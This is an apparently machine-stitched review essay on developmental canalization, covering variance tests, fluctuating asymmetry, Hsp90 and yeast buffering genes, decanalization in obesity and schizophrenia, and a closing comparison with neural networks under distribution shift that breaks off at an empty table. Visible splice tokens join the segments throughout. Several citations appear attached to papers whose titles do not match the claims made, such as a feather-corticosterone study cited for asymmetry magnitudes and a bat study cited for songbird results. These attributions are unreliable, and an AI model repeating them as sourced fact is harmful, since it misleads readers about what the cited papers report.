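The F-test and the related Bartlett's test also assume that the trait follows a bell curve. If it does not, a few extreme individuals can produce a significant result. Levene's test is less sensitive to extreme individuals because it compares how far individuals lie from their group's average without squaring the distances. The choice of test can decide the result. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (Milton, Ulane and Rutherford, 2006) reports one comparison of variation in thoracic bristle number between female flies with and without Hsp90 mutations, in which Bartlett's test gave p < 0.0001 and Levene's gave p = 0.45. Bristle number hardly varies in normal flies, so a few unusual ones can dominate the variance.

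A change in the mean complicates comparisons of scatter, as it does in breeding studies. Pertoldi and colleagues point out that the coefficient of variation corrects for this change only if the variance is proportional to the square of the mean. In many body measurements, the variance is proportional to the mean. If the mean of such a trait falls from 100 to 25, its variance should fall from 4 to 1. The coefficient of variation then doubles from 2% to 4% solely because the mean has fallen.

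No single correction for the mean suits every case. Pertoldi and colleagues examined wing measurements from 840 *Drosophila aldrichi* flies raised at three temperatures. Whether the variance rose or fell as the mean increased depended on the trait, sex, population and temperatures compared. They recommend plotting the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the mean to show any departure from the expected slope of 2.

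### Fluctuating asymmetry

To measure random variation in one individual, a researcher would need to know what its wing length would have been without accidents of development. *Response of fluctuating and directional asymmetry to selection on wing shape* explains that this value is usually unknown, but that paired traits offer a way around it. The left and right wings have the same genes and nearly the same surroundings, so random events should cause most of the difference between them. Small random differences between the two sides are called fluctuating asymmetry.

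The table shows four imaginary moths. A researcher has measured each wing twice, without looking at the first result.

| Moth | Right wing (mm) | Left wing (mm) | Average right minus average left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3, 20.5 | 20.0, 20.2 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 19.6, 19.8 | 19.8, 19.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.0, 19.8 | 20.1, 20.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 21.1, 20.9 | 20.9, 21.1 | 0 |

The researcher first checks that the differences average zero, as they do here. If right wings were consistently longer, the asymmetry would be directional, a regular feature of development. The differences should also cluster around zero. Male fiddler crabs always have one much larger claw, which can be on either side, so the differences average about zero even though hardly any crab is symmetric.

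The next step is to subtract measurement error. Repeated measurements of the same wing differ by 0.2 mm, which gives a single measurement an error variance of 0.2²/2 = 0.02 mm². Averaging two measurements halves this to 0.01 mm². Subtracting one wing from the other adds the error variances of both, so the last column has an error variance of 0.02 mm². The total variance of that column is 0.06 mm², so the real asymmetry has a variance of 0.04 mm², or a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, about 1% of wing length. If the researcher had measured each wing only once, the error variance would have been 0.04 mm², as large as that of the real asymmetry, and there would have been no way to tell the two apart.

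These proportions are realistic. *Supplementary feeding increases nestling feather corticosterone early in the breeding season* notes that asymmetry is typically 1% of a trait's size or less. Its measurements of sparrows' legs had a repeatability above 0.99 on each side, but measurement error could still have inflated the asymmetry. In *Mayfly emergence production and body length response to hydrology*, measurement error made up 6% to 20% of the variation between sides. Many common asymmetry formulas ignore this error. *Associations Between Developmental Stability, Canalization, and Phenotypic Plasticity* compared nine formulas on plant leaves and found similar trends with all of them, but only one subtracted measurement error.

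Even a perfect measurement of one individual's asymmetry is weak evidence of its developmental stability, because stability determines only how large a random left–right difference tends to be. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 mm in stable moths and 0.4 mm in unstable ones, an unstable moth will still be more symmetric than a stable one about 30% of the time. Averaging over several traits helps if the same instability affects all of them. Comparing groups is more reliable, because the spread of the differences can be estimated from many individuals.

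### Asymmetry as an indicator of stress

The main evidence in favour comes from insects. In a meta-analysis, *The use of fluctuating asymmetry as a measure*, Beasley, Bonisoli-Alquati and Mousseau (2013) concluded that asymmetry is a sensitive indicator of environmental stress. Stressors explained 36% of the variation in effects across studies. Effects were larger in the laboratory than in the field, and larger where researchers had confirmed that the stressor harmed survival, reproduction or a related trait. This pattern is expected if stress disturbs development. The novelty of the stressor made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected human-made stressors to have larger effects than natural ones.

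Studies of other animals provide some support. According to *Long-term patterns of forearm asymmetry in females of three syntopic bat species*, a comparison of tropical songbirds found more asymmetric wings and legs in fragmented than in continuous habitat. *Amniotic Fluid Deficiency and Congenital Abnormalities both Influence Fluctuating Asymmetry* (2013) examined human fetuses that had died and found that both conditions affected limb asymmetry.

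Results are much less consistent when researchers use asymmetry to detect stress in the wild. *Wing Shape Fluctuating Asymmetry in Flies* (2025) found more asymmetric houseflies near the centre of a pesticide-exposed area, but asymmetry did not increase with pesticide concentration. Studies of cities conflict even within the same kind of animal. In *Urbanization drives phenotypic differences but not asymmetry in the damselfly Ischnura elegans*, Sniegula and Wos (2026) cite studies that found increased asymmetry in some urban bees and lizards, the opposite in others, and no effect in a butterfly.

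In their own large study, they compared the left and right wings of about 700 damselflies from 22 Polish ponds, controlling for measurement error. Damselflies from more built-up surroundings had smaller heads and shorter thoraxes, so conditions did affect their growth, but their wings were no more asymmetric. Asymmetry did differ between ponds and years, for reasons the researchers could not identify. City ponds may not have been stressful enough, since their water was not consistently warmer. Adult wings may also be a poor record of stress earlier in life. Campero, De Block and colleagues (2008), in *Metamorphosis offsets the link between larval stress, adult asymmetry and individual quality*, argue that the change from larva to adult can break the link between early stress and adult asymmetry.

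The case for asymmetry as a measure of failing canalization is weakest for human health. Pound, Lawson and colleagues (2014), in *Facial fluctuating asymmetry is not associated with childhood ill-health*, scanned the faces of 4,732 British 15-year-olds whose parents had filled in questionnaires about their children's health since the children were infants. Asymmetry was unrelated to a child's number of infections, number of symptoms per year or share of years with health problems, with all three correlations between −0.03 and 0.01. The asymmetry score had a repeatability of 0.77, which would shrink a true correlation by only about 12%, so measurement error cannot have hidden a strong link. More asymmetric children had slightly lower IQs, but the correlation, −0.037 after correction for face size, accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in IQ.

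Earlier human studies had reported larger effects. In 2011 Stefan Van Dongen and Steven Gangestad combined 96 of them and found an average correlation of 0.18 between asymmetry and outcomes such as poor health and low attractiveness. It fell to about 0.10 after they corrected for publication bias, which arises when positive results are published more often than negative ones. Because asymmetry is a poor measure of developmental instability, they estimated that instability itself might correlate at about 0.3 with these outcomes, but this figure is very uncertain. A study needs nearly 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and several of the studies of facial asymmetry and health that Pound and colleagues review had fewer than 200.

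Publication bias has been a concern in this field for decades. *Detecting Publication Bias in Meta-analyses* (Palmer, 1999) used research on asymmetry and sexual selection as a case study. The University of Alberta's *Contributions to the scientific literature on subtle asymmetries* warns that a meta-analysis of selectively reported results reinforces the bias. However, Pound and colleagues cite one attempt to measure the bias, which found it unlikely to be serious. Researchers can avoid it by registering their analysis in advance. *A Pre-registered Meta-analysis Based on Three Empirical Studies* (Bushell, Heil and colleagues, 2021) did so and found no association between the stress hormone cortisol in the womb and asymmetry in infants. *Is the human face a biomarker of health?*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence on facial asymmetry "mixed and inconclusive".

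Asymmetry therefore works best for comparing groups in controlled experiments with a stressor known to be harmful, but there researchers can already see the harm in survival or fertility. The evidence does not support using asymmetry to diagnose stress in an unfamiliar population or poor health in one person.

### Yeast genes that keep identical cells alike

Researchers can measure random variation in single-celled organisms, which have no left and right wings to compare, by photographing hundreds of genetically identical cells. Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, used this approach to search for genes that limit such variation in baker's yeast. They analysed existing measurements of 4,718 strains, each lacking one gene. The data covered about 200 cells per strain and 220 traits, such as cell length and the position of the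 nucleus.

With so many strains, the researchers could estimate how scatter depends on the mean instead of assuming a rule. For each trait, they plotted every strain's standard deviation against its mean, fitted a curve, and measured how far each strain lay above or below it. They then reduced the 220 traits to 70 that did not duplicate one another and scored each strain on the 35 in which it was most unusually variable. This produced 502 candidate genes. Shuffling the data suggested that about a third were false positives, which leaves about 333 genes that normally keep identical cells alike.

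In a new experiment, 50 of the strongest candidates scored about twice as high as 50 other strains, confirming the difference. The strain without *RAD27* was a clear exception. Losing this gene greatly increases the mutation rate, so the cells in the original strain were probably no longer genetically identical. About a quarter of the candidate genes help maintain chromosomes, and losing some of these could also have increased genetic differences between cells. Levy and Siegal found that the known rates of chromosome damage were too low to explain the scatter, but they could not exclude every kind of mutation.

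Despite their deletions, 79% of the candidate strains grew more than 80% as fast as normal. The candidate genes also tended to have many partner genes whose loss kills the cell only when the candidate gene is missing too. Levy and Siegal infer that genes that partly back each other up keep cells alike, and that when one is missing, another performs much of its function, but less reliably.

Levy and Siegal call the genes capacitors, although the experiment measured only differences between cells with the same genotype. They left open whether the genes also hide the effects of alleles elsewhere in the genome, which the experiment did not test. The two yeast genes for Hsp90 were not among the candidates.

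### Correction during growth

Low scatter does not by itself show that development corrects its errors, because there may have been few errors to correct. Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021), in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form*, separate the two possibilities by following individuals over time. In their model, each individual has a target path of growth. From one year to the next,

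change in size = change in target − θ × (present deviation from target) + new disturbance.

The number θ (theta) is the strength of correction. If θ is 0.5, a skull that is 4 mm too large will be 2 mm too large a year later and 1 mm the year after, unless something else disturbs it. If θ is 0, deviations never shrink.

Very different values of θ can produce the same scatter. If θ is 0.5 and each year's new disturbances have a variance of 3, the variance around the target settles at 4. It also settles at 4 if θ is 0.1 and the disturbances have a variance of 0.76. Researchers could not distinguish these populations with a single survey of adults.

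Mitteroecker and Stansfield applied the model to 500 X-rays of 26 Americans, taken between birth and early adulthood. The variance in skull size roughly halved between ages two and five. The estimated correction was about 0.5 at age two to three and close to zero by age six. The frontal sinus, an air-filled space in the forehead, showed no correction, and differences in its size grew throughout childhood. The proportions of the upper airway, which a child needs for breathing, were among the most strongly corrected features.

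Measurement error and differences in growth timing can also look like correction. An overestimate in one year will usually be followed by a lower measurement in the next, but repeated measurements showed that this error was only 1–2% of the variation in skull size. Children who start their growth spurts at different ages diverge and then converge, which probably explains some of the apparent correction in skull shape in the mid-teens. Chance is harder to rule out in a sample of 26. Canalization in the strict sense also requires that the correction evolved because it stabilizes the skull, and the X-rays cannot show whether it did.

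### Whether the same mechanisms buffer all three kinds

If one mechanism resisted every kind of disturbance, disabling it should increase variation between strains, between flies of one strain, and between the two sides of a fly. Hsp90 has been the main test case. Milton and colleagues crossed flies carrying one mutant copy of the Hsp90 gene with males from nine inbred strains, and for each strain compared 50 sons that had inherited the mutation with 50 that had not. Flies within each group were nearly identical genetically, so the researchers could measure the three kinds of variation separately.

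The mutation had no significant effect on variation in wing size or in three of the six kinds of bristle. Its clearest effects were on bristles whose number hardly ever varies. Flies normally have four scutellar bristles, near the back of the thorax, but 35 of the 450 mutants had a different number, compared with 8 of the 450 control flies. In the scutellar and thoracic bristles, variation increased among flies of the same strain and between the two sides of single flies, and the effect of the mutation differed between strains. Genetic and random variation therefore increased together in these traits.

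The threshold model of genetic assimilation can explain this without any general buffer. Moving the average score about 0.7 standard deviations closer to the threshold would raise the share of abnormal flies from 8 in 450 to 35 in 450, even if the scores became no more variable. Alleles, food and chance all have more visible effects near the threshold. Milton and colleagues also favour a threshold explanation, and they doubt that Hsp90 evolved as a gene for canalization.

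In other traits, the different kinds of variation do not change together. Milton, Huynh and colleagues (2003) found in *Quantitative trait symmetry independent of Hsp90 buffering* that left–right symmetry in flies did not depend on Hsp90. Debat, Milton and colleagues (2006, *HSP90 and the quantitative variation of wing shape in Drosophila melanogaster*) fed larvae an Hsp90 inhibitor and saw no change in asymmetry or in differences between individuals. But when they bred one mutant Hsp90 allele into a standard background, both measures increased in all nine strains. Differences between strains did not increase, so the mutation made wing shape less reliable without releasing any hidden genetic variation. In zebrafish, *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* reports that reducing Hsp90 raised the relative frequency of embryos with a defect in only one eye. These are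 gross abnormalities, and a threshold could again turn a slight difference between the sides into a missing eye.

Random and genetic variation also respond differently in yeast, where deleting *HTZ1* made genetically identical cells more variable but did not generally increase the effects of new mutations. The two kinds of variation thus share some buffering, mainly in traits with thresholds, but researchers cannot use one as a substitute for the other.

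Growth correction suggests one reason why trait scatter and left–right asymmetry can diverge. A skull that returns to its target growth path can recover from an illness or from an allele that temporarily slowed its growth. But an allele that changes the target would keep its full effect, because growth would then correct towards the new target.

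## Human evidence: whether modern life has exposed hidden risk for metabolic and psychiatric disease

Obesity and type 2 diabetes have become much more common within a few generations, too fast for changes in allele frequency to be the main cause. In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed that decanalization explains part of the rise in such diseases. He argued that stabilizing selection had buffered processes such as blood sugar control, immunity and thinking over millions of generations, and that recent changes in how people live disturbed this buffering. As a result, alleles that once made little difference would now help determine who becomes ill.

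*Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders* lists suspected disturbances, including new diets, modern hygiene, different infections, city life, stress and artificial light. Population history also matters because human populations have grown and mixed so much in the past few thousand years that they are far from genetic equilibrium. Their alleles now occur in combinations that selection has had little time to act on.

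The hypothesis predicts that genetic differences in risk have grown, so evidence that modern diets make people heavier on average is not enough to support it.

### How greater variance raises disease rates

A threshold model like the one for Waddington's flies also describes disease. The underlying score, called liability, combines a person's genetic and other risks, and anyone above the threshold becomes ill. Suppose liability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, half of the variance is genetic, and the threshold is 2.

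| Change in the population | Mean | Genetic variance | Other variance | Above 2 (ill) | Below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Genetic variance doubles | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Other variance doubles | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Everyone's liability rises | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Genetic variance doubles and liability rises | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.3% | 2.3% |

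Doubling the genetic variance more than doubles the number of patients, although the average liability stays the same. The effect is greater for rarer diseases. For a disease whose threshold starts at 3 standard deviations above the mean, the share of people who are ill rises more than fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.72%.

Researchers cannot tell which change produced a disease rate of 5.1% unless they also know what happened at the low end of the distribution and whether the extra variance is genetic.

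### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Decanalization | Genetic differences in liability grow in both directions, by more than a change of scale would produce. Many risk alleles used to have little effect. |
| A shifted mean | Nearly everyone's liability rises. Each allele affects liability as much as before, and very low values become rarer. |
| Alleles that were once useful | Risk alleles show signs of past positive selection and still help people who live in the old way. |
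| Harmful mutations kept rare by selection | Risk alleles are mostly rare and recent, and they do harm in old and new environments alike. They explain why a disease persists, but not why it has become more common. |
| Better diagnosis | Recorded cases rise faster than directly measured traits such as blood sugar, and many of the extra cases are mild. |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same disease. Better diagnosis can account for little of the rise in obesity, because researchers have weighed and measured people for decades.

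*Lessons from Model Organisms* reports that a surprising number of the common alleles linked to disease are ancestral, meaning that the protective version arose later. This is evidence against recent harmful mutations being the main source of common risk. It is consistent with both decanalization and James Neel's 1962 hypothesis about diabetes, in which "thrifty" alleles helped people store energy when food was scarce and became harmful once it was plentiful. Under Neel's hypothesis, the alleles would have affected survival all along, so they would never have been hidden.

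A *Correction* (2025) to a paper on evolutionary mismatch describes how alleles that selection has made common can start to cause disease when the environment changes rapidly, and remain common until selection removes them. It adds that a locus may contribute to disease even if everyone carries the same allele, in which case the new environment would raise the average risk without creating any genetic differences.

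Human cells contain many alleles with conditional effects. Paaby and Gibson report that in the immune system, nearby genetic variants regulate more than half of the active genes. Which variants have an effect depends on the cell type and on whether researchers have exposed the cells to substances that provoke an immune response. But infections are common, so selection has probably acted on many of these alleles. A change in gene activity also does not necessarily cause disease.

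### Why a change of scale can look like an interaction

Researchers usually summarize inherited risk with a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many alleles. Suppose liability averages 0.5 in people with high scores and −0.5 in people with low scores, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that people are ill if their liability exceeds a threshold of 2. Then 6.7% of the high scorers and 0.6% of the low scorers are ill. If a new diet adds 0.5 to everyone's liability, these figures rise to 15.9% and 2.3%.

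Every allele has the same effect on liability as before, but the difference in risk between high and low scorers has grown from 6.1 to 13.6 percentage points, so the diet appears to have enlarged the genetic differences. It appears to have reduced them if we instead use the ratio of the two groups' risks, which has fallen from 10.8 to 7.

Measured traits present a similar difficulty. Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson (2022), in *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits*, illustrate it with body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In their example, the average BMI is 27, of which 12 units depend on genes and 15 do not. A harsher environment raises the gene-dependent part from 12 units to 14.

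| | BMI with a high score | BMI with a low score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual environment | 30.4 | 24.4 | 6.1 |
| Harsher environment, if genetic effects grow in proportion | 33.0 | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| Harsher environment, if genetic effects are dampened | 32.5 | 26.2 | 6.3 |

If the real gap is 6.3, a researcher who compares it with 6.1 will conclude that the environment has enlarged the genetic effects, while one who expected 7.1 will conclude that it has dampened them.

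In real data, the choice of scale can more than halve the estimated interaction between genes and environment. *Inferring Gene-by-Environment Interactions with a Bayesian Whole-Genome Regression Model* estimated how much of the variance in BMI comes from interactions between genes and 42 environmental variables. The estimate was 13.7% for ordinary BMI, 9.3% for its logarithm, and 5.9% after the BMI values were converted to ranks and fitted to a bell curve. The lowest figure is not necessarily the right one, because forcing the data into a bell curve can also remove real effects.

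### Body weight and the *FTO* gene

Common variants in the gene *FTO* are among the best-known genetic influences on weight. In 2012 Jian Yang, Peter Visscher and colleagues analysed about 170,000 people and found that the variance in BMI was about 7% higher in people with two copies of the risk allele than in people with none. Differences among people with the same *FTO* genotype can't come from that genotype, so other genes or their surroundings must affect carriers of the risk allele more strongly.

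A 7% rise in variance is small. In the threshold model, it would raise the share of people above the threshold of 2 from 2.3% to 2.7%. Yang's team found a clear effect on variance only at *FTO*. *Genome-wide variance quantitative trait locus analysis suggests small interaction effects* lists possible causes of such an effect, including interactions with the environment or other genes, several active variants close together, and the scale of measurement. Yang's team concluded that scale did not explain their result.

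*Variance-quantitative trait loci enable systematic discovery of gene-environment interactions* reports a later search covering 20 substances in the blood of 350,016 people. The search found 182 cases in which a locus affected the variance of a substance's level. In most of these, the locus also affected the average level, but only 4% of all loci with a clear effect on the average had a detectable effect on variance.

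### Genetic effects on weight across generations

If modern life has released hidden variation in weight, genetic differences in weight should have grown as obesity spread. Wright, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic risk for high body mass index*, tested this in 19,379 people from four British birth cohorts. The oldest cohort lived with food rationing until they were eight. In the youngest cohort, a fifth were obese by age 11, about four times the rate 20 years earlier.

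The table shows how much higher BMI was for each standard deviation of the polygenic score. The columns for ages 10–11 give the effect at the 10th centile of BMI (light children) and the 90th (heavy children).

| Year of birth | Light children, age 10–11 | Heavy children, age 10–11 | Average, age 16 | Average, age 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 1958 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
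| 1970 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 2000–02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.90 | – |

By age 16, the score had about twice the effect in the youngest cohort as in the oldest, and the increase was concentrated among heavier children. Comparing the cohorts at the same age is essential because genetic effects on weight also change as people get older. Sanz-de-Galdeano, Terskaya and Upegui (2020) found that a genetic risk score's effect on BMI grew between adolescence and adulthood in Americans born from 1974 to 1983 (*Association of a genetic risk score with BMI along the life-cycle*). In a survey comparing young and old people in a single year, this change with age could look like historical change.

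The share of variance that the score explained did not change consistently between the British cohorts. It peaked at 5.4% in people born in 1946 and 4.3% in those born in 2000–02. The score also predicted people's rank within their own generation about equally well across generations. Other influences on weight therefore seem to have grown along with the genetic ones, so these results are mostly compatible with a change of scale.

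Wright and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the analysis with a more accurate score, based on more than five million people. Genes made a larger relative contribution in the youngest cohort, measured by either variance explained or prediction of rank. A change of scale cannot explain better prediction of rank, because stretching a scale leaves everyone in the same order. The five million included some members of the two oldest cohorts, but this overlap should make the score look better in those cohorts, not in the youngest. The main weakness is missing data. Fewer than half of the eligible people in three of the cohorts had usable genetic data, and heavier people were more likely to drop out.

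Wright and colleagues note that median BMI has risen only a little and the share of underweight people has hardly changed, while the heaviest people have become much heavier. Greater variance alone would also have produced more underweight people. The last row of the threshold table, which combines greater variance with a higher mean, comes closer to this pattern.

These cohorts do not show whether the same alleles matter as before. *Distinct explanations underlie gene-environment interactions in the UK Biobank* (2025) tests this by estimating the genetic correlation between environments. The correlation falls below 1 if different alleles matter in each environment or if the alleles' relative effects change. The alleles in the moth example would lower it because they affect wing length only in the heat. If the environment instead strengthens every genetic effect by the same proportion, the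 correlation stays at 1.

Heritability would then rise, unless non-genetic effects grew too. *Gene-environment interactions*, a blog post, argues that environments acting on broad processes such as metabolism should amplify genetic and non-genetic effects together. Most of the British cohort results fit this description better than they fit a selective release of hidden alleles.

### The most direct test so far

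Nagpal and colleagues, including Gibson, used data from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. They divided 408,925 White British participants into high- and low-exposure groups for each of 151 exposures, such as diet, smoking and childhood circumstances, and compared how disease rates rose with polygenic score in the two groups.

Left- and right-handed people had almost identical curves for obesity. People who ate a lot of beef were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be obese, whatever their score. At very low scores, slow or average walkers were hardly more likely to be obese than brisk walkers, but the gap was about 20 percentage points at middle scores and up to 30 at high ones. Across all traits and exposures, about a fifth of comparisons showed signs of an interaction.

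As the liability example shows, a gap in disease rates can widen without any interaction. The researchers therefore calculated how much wider the gap should be at high scores than at low ones if the effects of the score and the exposure added together on the liability scale.

| Condition | Exposure | Observed widening (percentage points) | Expected without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Walking pace | 29.0 | 23.8 |
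| Obesity | Mother smoked around the time of birth | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Obesity | Birth weight | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Obesity | Heavy physical work | −3.0 | 3.3 |
| Coronary artery disease | Sex | 27.6 | 14.9 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Walking pace | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| Depression | Household income | −3.4 | 0.3 |

Additive effects on the liability scale account for about four-fifths of the widening for walking pace and obesity. Some of the rest may be reverse causation, because obesity can make people walk more slowly. Reverse causation is less of a concern for birth weight and the mother's smoking, since both came long before adult obesity, but those results could reflect a family's wider circumstances.

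When Nagpal and colleagues analysed BMI as a continuous measurement, 32 of 126 exposures increased genetic differences by more than expected, and only two may have reduced them. For waist-to-hip ratio, eight exposures increased genetic differences and 20 reduced them. Both traits are related to body fat, so modern life does not seem to have weakened the buffering of metabolism in general. The researchers suggest that stabilizing selection has acted differently on the two traits.

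The study supports the claim that some unhealthy conditions enlarge genetic differences in weight. It is weaker evidence for Gibson's historical claim, because all the participants lived in modern Britain. The labels also depend on which group counts as normal, since an increase in genetic differences becomes a decrease if the comparison is reversed. The researchers had no second population to check their results against, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average.

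The individual interactions are also small. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Gene-environment interaction explains a part of missing heritability*, tested 14 lifestyle factors in 331,282 UK Biobank participants. Only physical activity, smoking and how often people drank alcohol interacted significantly with genes under both methods. By one method, the interaction with physical activity accounted for 0.45% of the variance in BMI.

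### Populations and flies on new diets

People who still live in traditional ways offer a comparison closer to Gibson's claim. *FTO gene variation and measures of body mass in an African population* (Hennig, Fulford and colleagues, 2009) tested 16 *FTO* variants in up to 2,208 mostly lean Gambians. Several are associated with BMI in Europeans, but none was associated with birth weight or early weight gain in the Gambians. The hypothesis predicts this result if *FTO* matters only when food is plentiful. However, a variant that marks the active allele in Europeans may not mark it in Africans, so the difference could come from ancestry instead of diet.

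A fairer comparison is between members of the same people who live differently. In 2020, Amanda Lea, Julien Ayroles and colleagues reported that Turkana people living in Kenyan cities had poorer metabolic health than Turkana herders. This shows that way of life matters, but a shift in mean metabolic health would explain the difference as well as decanalization would.

Other studies infer decanalization from variance alone. *Phenotypic decanalization driven by social determinants could explain variance patterns for glycemia* attributes differences in the variance of blood sugar in urban Argentina to social conditions. As with the moth clones, this variance could rise without any change in the effects of alleles.

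With flies, researchers can assign the diet, which rules out reverse causation. In 2023 Luisa Pallares, Ayroles and colleagues published an experiment in which they raised outbred fruit flies on either a standard or a high-sugar diet and sequenced more than 10,000 of them as the populations aged. An allele that shortens life becomes rarer among the survivors, so they could estimate each allele's effect from its change in frequency. Alleles that shortened life tended to have stronger effects in flies on the high-sugar diet. A high-sugar diet can therefore make existing alleles more harmful, though the result does not show that a buffer had failed.

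*Outbred Drosophila populations reveal diet-dependent genetic effects on development time* (Bai, Shabbir and colleagues, 2026) mapped the genetic variants that affect how fast flies develop. The associations were concentrated in the genome on a low-sugar diet and more widely scattered on a high-sugar diet. Some variants were associated with relatively early development on low sugar and delayed development on high sugar. These resemble Neel's thrifty alleles more than hidden variants, because they affect development on both diets.

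### Schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders

In 2011 John McGrath, Anthony Hannan and Gibson extended the hypothesis to schizophrenia. They argued that the human brain is especially easy to decanalize because the cortex expanded recently in evolutionary terms, which left little time for buffering to evolve, and because the brain relies on input from its surroundings to develop normally. They suggested that a lack of vitamin D before birth might be one of the disturbances, and that it might help explain why schizophrenia is more common among dark-skinned migrants to northern countries and among people raised in cities.

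These patterns suggest that the environment matters, but not that it has increased genetic variance. McGrath and colleagues cite a British study in which schizophrenia was nine times as common among African Caribbeans. If the usual risk is 1%, a ninefold rise requires either raising everyone's liability by about one standard deviation or tripling the total variance. If half the variance was initially genetic and only that half grew, it would have to grow fivefold, so a shift in the mean seems more plausible.

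In some recent psychiatry, "canalization" has a different meaning. In 2023 Robin Carhart-Harris, Karl Friston and colleagues used the word for patterns of thought and behaviour that have become entrenched and hard to change. Canalization in their sense contributes to mental illness, whereas in Gibson's hypothesis illness follows from the loss of canalization.

Physical signs of disturbed development are more common in people with schizophrenia. *25 years into research with the Méhes Scale* reports that patients have more minor physical anomalies, small unusual features that do not affect health, such as an oddly shaped ear. In 1986 Therese Markow and Kevin Wandler also found greater left–right asymmetry in patients' fingerprints. Fingerprints form before birth, so neither the illness nor its treatment can have caused the difference. But an infection, a harmful mutation or chance could disturb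 development in the womb without exposing any hidden alleles.

Newer genetic data give more support to the rival explanations. A 2022 study of more than 76,000 patients linked common variants in 287 regions of the genome to schizophrenia. Another study that year found that rare damaging mutations in ten genes greatly increase the risk. These mutations have large effects that are not hidden, and selection should keep them rare because people with schizophrenia have fewer children on average. The common variants could include alleles that had little effect in the past, but researchers cannot measure those earlier effects.

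Hidden risk alleles should have larger effects in people exposed to a suspected disturbance. In 2019 Sinan Guloksuz and colleagues reported that a high polygenic score and exposures such as regular cannabis use or childhood abuse together raised the risk of schizophrenia by more than the sum of their separate effects. The threshold model also predicts this when the effects add together on the scale of liability, so the result is not specific to decanalization.

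Nagpal and colleagues did allow for this problem when they tested depression. Four exposures passed their stricter cut-off, about as many as they expected by chance, and two of these increased genetic differences while two reduced them. The polygenic score for depression explains little of the variation in risk, and many participants reported their own symptoms, so the test could have missed a real effect.

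## Neural networks under distribution shift: where the comparison with buffering holds and where it fails

A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network gives the desired outputs for a set of examples. Many settings of the weights can fit the same examples about equally well, much as many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Two networks that produce similar outputs for familiar inputs may therefore produce different outputs under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network later receives. The training data correspond to a population's usual environments, and differences between networks that do not affect performance on those data correspond to hidden genetic variation.

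### Biologists who compare evolution with learning

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compared canalization with over-fitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They simulated the evolution of gene networks using eight target patterns, each a different combination of the same parts. The population experienced only three of the eight, in rotation. It first got better at producing the whole set. Later it kept improving on the three familiar patterns, but its fit to the whole set got worse.

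Methods that reduce over-fitting in machine learning also helped in the simulation. Random variation in the targets delayed the decline, and a fitness penalty for strong connections prevented it. With a penalty that favoured fewer connections, the networks could produce all eight patterns. The simulation supports a link between canalization and poor performance in new conditions, but it measured what a single developmental system could produce, not the amount of hidden variation among individuals.

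Frank (2023) argues in *Robustness and complexity* that when a system corrects the errors of its parts, selection on those parts weakens, and they become more variable or less reliable. Similarly, once designers of computer storage spread copies of data over several disks, the failure of one disk mattered less, so they could use cheaper disks that failed more often. Frank connects this idea with neural networks that have far more weights than they need. Such networks often perform well on new data, which he describes as an unsolved puzzle. He suggests that if dense connections help a system learn, organisms with densely wired gene regulation may adapt especially quickly to new challenges. His comparison is about successful learning and doesn't address failure in new conditions.

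Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, comes closer to the parallel with hidden variation by pointing out that different forms of gene regulation may produce the same phenotype in every environment a population has met so far, but different phenotypes in a new one. He nevertheless expects larger systems to cope better with new environments, because learning tends to settle on simple solutions when many solutions fit equally well. The article contains no new data, so evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers train the same network many times.

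### Copies that match in training and differ elsewhere

Training usually starts with at least some random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so researchers can change it to produce copies of a network that differ only by chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started with BERT, an early language model that had already been trained on a large body of text (pretraining). They trained 100 copies further (fine-tuning) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentences of the kind used in fine-tuning, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

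They then tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose the shortcut of assuming that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. For example, "The baker thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the baker". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, but their scores were fairly consistent in five of the six broad categories of test sentence.

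D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on familiar data but differ elsewhere. They distinguish this from failures caused by misleading training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network may learn to associate ink with cancer. Every network trained on such photographs should then fail in much the same way on photographs without ink.

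D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with much broader pretraining. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
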